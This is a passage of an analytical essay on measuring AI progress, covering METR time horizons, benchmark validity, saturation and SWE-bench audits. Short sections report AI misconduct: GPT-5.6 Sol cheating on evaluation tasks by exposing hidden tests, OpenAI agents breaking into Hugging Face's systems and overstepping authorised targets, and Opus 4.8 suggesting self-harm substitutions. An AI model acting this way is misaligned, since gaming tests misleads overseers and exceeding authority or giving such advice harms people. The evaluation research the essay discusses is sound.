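Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the bend more carefully. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted later models. The series were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first three had sped up. The best predictor across them was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two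 to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the new rate is uncertain.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily fail to show up in it. The three series that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

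### One set of models, several curves

All these rates assume that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) objects that we have no reason to think this is true of most benchmarks. The designer chooses which tasks to include, and if many of them are about equally difficult, a modest improvement in a model can raise its score by 20 points. The same improvement might raise it by only five on a test whose tasks vary more in difficulty.

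Gregory Lewis extends the objection to nearly every measure of AI progress in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that we need an interval scale to talk about pace. On such a scale, one extra unit is always the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A mathematics test can show that one student is better than another, but not that a student who scores six out of ten is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores four.

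An invented example makes the problem concrete. Four models come out a year apart and take the same set of tasks:

| Model | Share of tasks completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15 minutes |
| B | 52% | 1 hour |
| C | 64% | 4 hours |
| D | 76% | 16 hours |

The same models can seem to improve at different paces depending on the measure. The share of tasks completed rises by 12 points every year, which is a straight line. The horizon rises by 45 minutes, then three hours, then 12 hours, which is an exponential. The percentage growth in the share completed falls from 30% to 23% to 19%, so by that measure progress seems to be slowing.

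METR's real data show much the same pattern. Lewis finds that when the horizon doubles, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by about six percentage points. He sees the ECI's straight line and METR's exponential as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes.

The four models stay in the same order under any rescaling that keeps higher values higher, however much it stretches or squeezes the gaps. Rescaling also doesn't change how long it took to get from one level to another, such as the three years from A's level to D's. But whether B to C was a bigger step than A to B depends on the scale, and so does any claim that progress is linear, exponential or slowing down.

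### Hours as a natural unit

Lizka makes an exception for METR's time horizon because it estimates a quantity that exists outside the test. An hour of work is the same length on any benchmark, and employers pay for it. So "models can handle tasks twice as long as they could a few months ago" has a clear meaning, unlike "twelve points better."

Lewis is not satisfied with this reply. METR puts the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes after the correction and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between these two releases would be a greater advance than everything from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. He finds that absurd, and suggests that the trend is exponential because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. A mathematics student might solve in an hour a problem that would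 take Lewis weeks with a textbook, but he doesn't think this makes the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. His idea fits studies of test questions, which find that the times people take roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

I would make a narrower claim than either of them. Hours are a natural unit of task length, but nobody has yet found a natural unit of capability.

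METR's doubling time is a meaningful measure of pace, but only of how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. A model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

### Whether the bend in 2024 is real

Smooth rescaling can change the overall shape of a curve, but it preserves a sudden change in pace. If the slope triples at some date, it still triples after rescaling, because the rescaling stretches the line by the same factor just before and just after that date. So the scale objection alone does not explain away a sharp break like the one Epoch found. The break could still be an illusion if the measure itself changed at that point, and Lewis thinks it may have.

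METR's suite combines the very short SWAA tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where models have finished the SWAA tasks and start on the HCAST ones. A long task is a chain of short steps, so a small gain in reliability on each step has a larger effect on the whole task. Suppose a model gets 95% of single steps right and its successor gets 99%. The gain is four points on single-step tasks, but on tasks that need ten correct steps in a row, success rises 30 points, from 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, to 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Steady improvement in the models would then look like an acceleration once they reached the longer tasks.

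The ECI could have a similar fault. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards, many of them about mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, separate models about 1.5 times as sharply on average as older ones. Lewis suspects that testers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, and that this skewed the ECI towards what the new models were good at. If so, the ECI and METR's horizon share a distortion and do not corroborate each other.

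Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration would produce much the same data. WeirdML doesn't settle the matter either. Lewis would expect its straight line because it is a single benchmark, with no join between old and new tests, but Epoch would expect the same line if developers had not trained for WeirdML's conditions. Acceleration is still the more natural reading of three of the four series, but those three overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.

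### Errors in the human times

The harshest criticism of METR's series concerns the people who did the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, Witkin argues that the measurements of how long humans took are too poor to support any conclusion. The original suite relied on 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by people METR found mainly through its staff's professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task, so most of them could earn more by working slowly. When METR compared the hired engineers with its own staff on problems from METR's code, the staff were 5 to 18 times faster.

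METR gave Transformer no comment before publication, but Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, answers several criticisms of this kind in a note for METR (2026). He agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and that readers overstate the precision of the results. But he argues that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any model's exact horizon. If every task length is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor, and the doubling time doesn't change. This error is constant, like those in the earlier examples, but it multiplies the figures instead of adding to them.

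Witkin replies that the error is probably not constant. Expertise can't save much time on a two-minute task, but it might turn a ten-hour task into a two-hour one. METR would then overstate the length of long tasks more than short ones, and the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones. Kwa thinks this wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. He also says his METR colleague Tom Cunningham worries that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the current suite that take eight hours or more.

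From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 205-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks tenfold compared with tasks of a few minutes, the real growth would be about 20-fold, and the doubling time would be eight months. Opus 4.6 would still be far ahead of GPT-4, but the pace would be no faster than the seven-month doubling that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025.

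A tenfold difference is an extreme assumption, although METR's staff were up to 18 times faster than its contractors in that one comparison. METR's Alexander Barry has estimated the effect of random errors in task lengths. These errors are large, with only about 80% of the estimates within a factor of four of the true value. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Even a 60% reduction would only lengthen the doubling time in the example from four and a half months to five and a half.

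### Too few long tasks

The horizons of the newest models are the least certain, because they depend on very few tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. Even for Opus 4.5, whose horizon is well below that limit, the 95% confidence interval in January ran from about 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Kwa says he has no idea whether its true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

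The choice of curve matters more near this limit. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the results were better. The original horizon was longer because a few failures on easy tasks made the whole curve shallower, and there were too few very long tasks to stop a shallow curve from falling to 50% success only at longer task lengths. Other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

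A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes the horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, it drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine, but the estimate still depends heavily on those five problems.

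This was already a problem in 2025. As *How to game the METR plot* points out, the best models that year had horizons of one to four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite better, and the new doubling time is within the old margin of error. But the models themselves had not changed, so the choice of tasks alone can shift the doubling time by about a month.

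METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are hard to add because METR has to find people who will spend days on each one. A comment under *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an article on the LessWrong forum, says that the existing human completion times took several researcher-years to collect. It adds that most jobs of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, so tasks that are easy to grade become less realistic as they get longer.

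### Half the time, or four times out of five

A model that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who can't easily check its work. METR therefore also publishes an 80% time horizon, which it reads off the same curve:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

A model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon when the fitted curve has a slope of about 0.6. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes and the 50% horizon is 12 hours. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, though that is not a real measurement. Kwa says that estimating 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied, almost error-free tasks for each range of lengths.

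The 80% horizon has grown at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, which suggests that the trend does not depend on the level of reliability. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two fitted numbers for each model. The gap between the horizons matters more for claims about usefulness. Some work is only worth handing over if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and we can infer very little from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon about how much of that work it can do.

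### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different figures. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings, so the choice of rule shifts the estimate by more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

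None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheated task as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and if each generation cheats more than the last, the increase in cheating would look like progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That seems sensible, but the judgement can't also count as evidence for the trend, because it relies on the trend.

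### Other kinds of work

METR's suite is mostly software tasks, and the pace might be different in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a simpler version of the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with less robust data. It found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Those for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At one doubling every seven months, that puts visual computer use three to four years behind software.

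Some evidence from 2026 points the other way. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as showing no growth in the horizon between January and July. The horizon would have almost tripled in that time if it had doubled every four months. Six months of results from one company are not enough to establish a slowdown, particularly if they are as noisy as METR's. But the tasks come from OpenAI's actual work, so a longer flat stretch would cast serious doubt on METR's trend as a guide to the pace of AI research.

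### Forecasts of scores

A useful trend should also predict results it wasn't fitted to. METR's 2025 papers reported that models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would reach 3.3 hours a year later, and at the four-month pace it would reach eight hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or just over seven on its private tasks. The faster trend therefore predicted the result fairly well, while the slower one was much too low.

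Forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had gone at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the length of task models can do without first writing out their reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that length at probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, although the estimate is rough because the model scores so close to the top of the test.

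Longer-range forecasts depend more on the choice of curve than on the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable curves fit METR's past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR replied under the same article that the data since 2019 favour a steady exponential or something slightly faster, which narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers already spend a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. METR's suite may no longer be able to show whether this happens.

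### Forecasts of events

The same uncertainty has a much larger effect on predictions of what AI will do to the world. AI Futures' forecasting model has a setting for how long each doubling of the horizon takes compared with the one before. At 1, every doubling takes the same time, while at 0.92 each takes 8% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take 20 months at a setting of 1 and 17 months at 0.92, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But at 0.92, even infinitely many doublings would take only 4 / (1 − 0.92) = 50 months, after which the horizon would be infinite.

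According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing the setting from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. Kwa reports that the same setting can put the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Both dates fit the record so far, so we can't tell from METR's trend which is more likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict both benchmark scores and events. It says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defined this as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

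The experts' mistakes about scores are a reason to consider earlier dates, but they don't show how much earlier. That depends on how a higher score or a longer horizon translates into doing a whole job, which can't be determined from METR's tasks because none of them involves working with a person over several exchanges. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project if it got a manager's usual feedback, or only if it could do the whole job alone, and says there is no right answer based on the current tasks.

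## What reviews of benchmark design find missing

Like METR's suite, other benchmarks leave things out. Researchers can find many of these gaps by examining each test's design, without running a model.

### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered 21 questions about each one, such as what it was supposed to measure and where its questions came from.

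Only about 41% of the benchmarks reviewed have a widely accepted definition of the ability they claim to test. Benchmark makers defined the ability in 78.2% of cases, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness".

The questions are often second-hand. Of the 445 benchmarks, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Some makers simply took whatever data was easy to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling: 12.3% relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part. (A later passage in the paper gives 27.0% as the total.)

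The AIME, a calculator-free exam with deliberately easy numbers, illustrates this problem. If a model's score on AIME problems rises from 20% to 90%, the model has become much better at contest mathematics, and the easy numbers don't cast doubt on that. But the scores are not evidence of a similar gain on calculations with large, awkward numbers, which a reader might expect if the benchmark's makers call it a test of "mathematical ability".

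Whether a benchmark is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics questions, but they are less comfortable with people citing it as evidence of logical reasoning.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with margins of error or statistical tests. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of about 5.5 points, so a two-point lead over a rival is weak evidence that a model is better. A 40-point lead over a model from three years earlier is too large for a missing margin to put in doubt. The omission mostly weakens claims about which of today's models is best.

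The percentages warrant some caution because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also gives little-used and famous benchmarks equal weight. It leaves out everything after 2024, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and tests that companies released without peer review. So it is better evidence about how the field generally designs benchmarks than about the few tests behind most headlines.

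### The benchmarks that developers quote

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks that people do use. They started with 190 found in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports. They then added some widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps.

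To measure saturation, they compare the best model's score on each benchmark with the fifth-best:

saturation index = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reach that level.

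That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They didn't want a few enormous benchmarks to dominate the results, so they treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. A test with 2,500 questions counts as one with 50. If its top scores are near 90%, it is classed as highly saturated when the fifth model is within about 3.6 points of the first. With the real number of questions, the limit would be about half a point. When the researchers tried the real number, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18.3% remained in the same one of five saturation bands. The finding that larger tests are less saturated also partly results from the formula, because a larger *n* lowers the index for any given gap.

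A high index doesn't mean that models have mastered the task. Five models that all score 40% would produce a high index, just as five models that all score 98% would. A saturated benchmark can still distinguish today's models from much older ones.

### What the whole collection leaves out

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks and describes gaps that no single benchmark could fill. It finds that most tests use text and that safety tests are almost entirely in English. A typical test also runs once, without people or other AI systems taking part.

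Eriksson and colleagues cite an example from medicine, a 2023 study by Blagec and others that compared existing clinical benchmarks with the tasks medical practitioners wanted AI to do. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and none covered the tasks practitioners considered most urgent. Rising scores on those benchmarks were therefore poor evidence that models were becoming more useful to these practitioners.

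The review can't show how common each fault is, because it deliberately draws on critical papers, found by starting with well-known ones and following their citations. It also stops at the end of 2024.

### What would justify saying that models reason better

Even a test of the right subject can measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray model that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs but was actually recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

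How could we rule out something similar when a model does well on a reasoning test? Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity from psychology in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a reasoning test is valid only if the ability to reason exists in the model and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. The X-ray test fails this standard because the drains caused the high score. Freiesleben thinks the standard is too demanding for language models. Researchers have found mechanisms inside them for narrow tasks such as adding numbers, but nothing that corresponds to reasoning in general.

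Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account is about what people conclude from a score. If a law firm wants to use a model's bar-exam result to decide whether the model can review contracts, the firm needs evidence that the result supports that conclusion. The account avoids the question of what exists inside the model, but Freiesleben objects that it also offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

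Freiesleben prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They define an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a set of expected relations between that ability, other abilities and specific tasks. In Freiesleben's example, a theory of human intelligence, reasoning includes continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. It should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

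A benchmark maker would first write down these expectations and then build a separate test for each task. Two independent tests of the same task should give similar results. If a company wants to use the score to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the score should predict how well models do that. Finally, the maker would combine the tests into a reasoning score and check whether it correlates with the other abilities as expected. If it doesn't, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature.

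The last check is harder to apply to language models than he suggests. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, as the previous sections showed, so a reasoning test would probably correlate with a test of emotional intelligence too. In people, that would suggest the test measures something besides reasoning, but in models it might only mean that newer and larger ones are better at both. Researchers would need to compare models of similar age and size. They would also need to repeat the check with each generation, because a test that once measured reasoning could later measure memorised answers.

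Freiesleben's standard seems right for the claim that models are better at reasoning in the human sense, but it is stricter than necessary for the claim that they solve more problems on a particular test.

### Tests go where marking is easy

The more serious objection concerns which abilities benchmarks test at all. An ability is easy to test if a program can mark the answers. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching to score at least some answers, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

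Tasks that are easy to mark are also easy to train on, so the abilities with the most tests may also improve fastest. Commercial interest adds to this, since Eriksson and colleagues find that many benchmarks come from industry and concentrate on tasks with high potential economic reward. The gains that developers emphasise fit this pattern. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists agentic coding, computer use, long knowledge-work tasks, mathematics and science, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a similar list.

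Suppose people care about 100 abilities, and benchmarks cover 30 of them. In one world, all 100 improve by 20 points. In another, the 30 tested abilities improve by 20 points and the other 70 don't improve, so the average gain is six points. Benchmark scores are the same in both worlds. Unless the tested and untested abilities are connected in some way, we can't tell from the scores which world we are in.

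Ho and colleagues found that models do almost as well on benchmarks that developers don't advertise, which makes it less likely that models improve only where developers are trying to raise a published score. But the comparison leaves out abilities that are hard to mark, because even unadvertised benchmarks need a practical marking method.

Test makers also have a reason to look for models' weaknesses, since a test that every model passes attracts little interest. HLE filtered out questions that models could already answer, which favors questions that expose weaknesses, but only among the kinds of question that are practical to mark.

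### Ten abilities, chosen in advance

A fairer check would start with a list of abilities not chosen for ease of marking or commercial value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It takes ten broad abilities from the same theory of human intelligence that Freiesleben uses, scores each out of ten, and assesses GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). A total of 100 would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

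| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
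| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Seven of the ten abilities improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to a few well-tested skills. But 12 of the 30 points gained come from images and sound, including both points in working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no credit for handling images or sound, so much of that gain reflects OpenAI's decision to add new kinds of input and output. These abilities improved even though benchmarks mostly test text, but OpenAI had clearly worked on them.

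The abilities that did not improve cast more doubt on claims of broad progress. An assessor might test long-term memory by asking a model to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. Neither model scored any points on tasks of this kind. Both scored four out of six for producing ideas and words fluently, and zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

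A score of zero can hide improvement, just as a score near 100% can. A model that halves its rate of false statements may still get no points for accuracy if it makes them often. For both models, the speed score combines full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic with zeros on the other seven tests, many of which need fast handling of images or sound.

GPT-5's working memory score is an example of the conflicts that Freiesleben describes. GPT-5 gets seven out of ten for reasoning but only four for working memory, although the two usually go together in people. This may be because the working memory tests include images and sound, rather than because the reasoning tests are too easy. GPT-5 gets full marks for working memory with text and loses points only on images and sound. Whether the scores conflict therefore depends on whether "working memory" has to include images and sound.

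Users can also work around some weaknesses by pasting yesterday's notes into the prompt or letting the model search for facts it might otherwise invent. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become expensive and eventually fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. For shorter jobs, though, a model with good notes may be enough. The missing memory weakens the claim that models have improved in every area more than the claim that they have become more useful.

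The total of 57 can also mislead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting every ability equally and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could count as generally intelligent, however well it did elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues make much the same point about their own total and recommend publishing the full profile.

### Abilities that got worse

The profile covers only two models, too few to show a trend, and GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model. To show that an ability has stagnated, researchers would need to run the same test under the same conditions on at least three successive generations of models. Most of the evidence from 2026 compares only one generation with the next, and some of those comparisons show a decline.

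According to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, vision and following instructions, but worse at finding several separate pieces of information in a long text. Its successor, Opus 4.8, did worse in conversations about mental health. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes cases in which the model suggested replacing one method of self-harm with a supposedly safer one. Anthropic reduced the problem on its own website by strengthening the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The problem had appeared mainly when outside developers used the model without such a prompt.

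These cases refute the claim that every new model is better at everything. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that most abilities improve over several years, since a later release may regain abilities that an earlier one lost.

Developers also admit that their tests miss things. In September 2026, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning is about whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally to tests of ability. In an earlier example, Anthropic called Opus 4.6's safety behaviour "more context-dependent than we'd like", according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, another LessWrong post. The model had learned to refuse certain requests in chat but did not reliably refuse them when using tools.

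Developers' internal tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work are fully saturated and that the company now relies on "vibes". If he is right, Anthropic has no score that could show whether its next model is more autonomous.

### When a weakness gets its own test

Defenders of broad progress can reply that models have also improved on tests designed to expose their weaknesses, as the steep rise in HLE scores shows. A more recent example is an evaluation of behaviour that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July 2026. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time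 without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra.

That large change between two models has at least two possible explanations. Astra may be better at understanding what users want in general, or OpenAI may have trained it to avoid this particular kind of mistake, in which case it could still overstep in situations that look different. OpenAI also wrote the test, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. A measured failure rate of zero is also less reassuring when there are few trials. A model with no failures in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

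The same launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes puzzles intended to be new to the models. He calls Astra a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. This is better evidence of general ability because the puzzles are designed to be unfamiliar, but OpenAI chose the quotation for its own announcement. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles without seeing the ones in the test.

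It may not matter which explanation is right for a customer whose task resembles those in the tests, because targeted training is still progress on the tasks it targets. It does matter for other tasks, because if developers repair one weakness at a time, as in the "contingent" explanation, untested weaknesses may remain until someone finds them.

Reviews of benchmark design can't settle whether language models are steadily improving. When a reasoning benchmark uses borrowed questions and has no accepted definition of reasoning, its scores are weak evidence that models reason better, though the models may still reason better. Likewise, because practitioners' most urgent tasks had no benchmarks, nobody could tell from the scores whether models were good or bad at them.

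## Audits of test items, leaked answers and test conditions

Even a well-designed benchmark gives misleading scores if some of its questions are faulty, if models have seen the answers, or if testers run it in different ways. To find these problems, someone has to check each question or repeat the test under other conditions. OpenAI and Epoch AI have done this for benchmarks that developers often quote.

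### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. After the model changes the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the repair works. The second checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model has to pass every test in both sets.

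The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail. In 2024, OpenAI tried to deal with this by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, released the year before, and keeping the 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that scores rose sharply at first, but that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Either models were improving more slowly or something was wrong with the tasks they still failed.

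### Correct repairs that fail

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests require details that the task description doesn't specify. For one task, which concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for work that nobody asked the model to do. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

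The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% was already close to that. The slowdown is poor evidence that models had stopped getting better at repairing software, because scores had little room left to rise.

Faults like these lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, just as wrong answer keys do. The number of faulty tasks stays the same, but the error in the scores grows as models improve, so the scores understate progress.

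OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that accept bad repairs. Project maintainers did find such tests when they read repairs that had passed.

### Fixes recalled from memory

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them involves Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which isn't specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might remember that too, but such knowledge doesn't help with a fix that nobody has written yet.

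To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get a model to reveal details it could only know from training. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the lines that a fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID number.

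This is strong evidence that answers leaked, but weaker evidence of how much the leaks raised scores. A model that can recite a fix under questioning may not use it during the test, or might have solved the task without it. OpenAI says models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figure for the difference.

The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much leaks could have affected scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory and an earlier model solved none, leaks would have added 6.2 points to the gap between the two, about as much as the best score rose in those six months. The effect would be larger if leaks also helped on ordinary tasks.

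This error has probably grown, since the tasks have been public since 2023 and each new model has had more chances to learn from them. But OpenAI questioned only recent models, so its results don't show how much more they remember than older ones. OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. That is fair for the last few points but doesn't follow for the large early gains, and OpenAI itself says that the benchmark was a strong signal of progress after its release.

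### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

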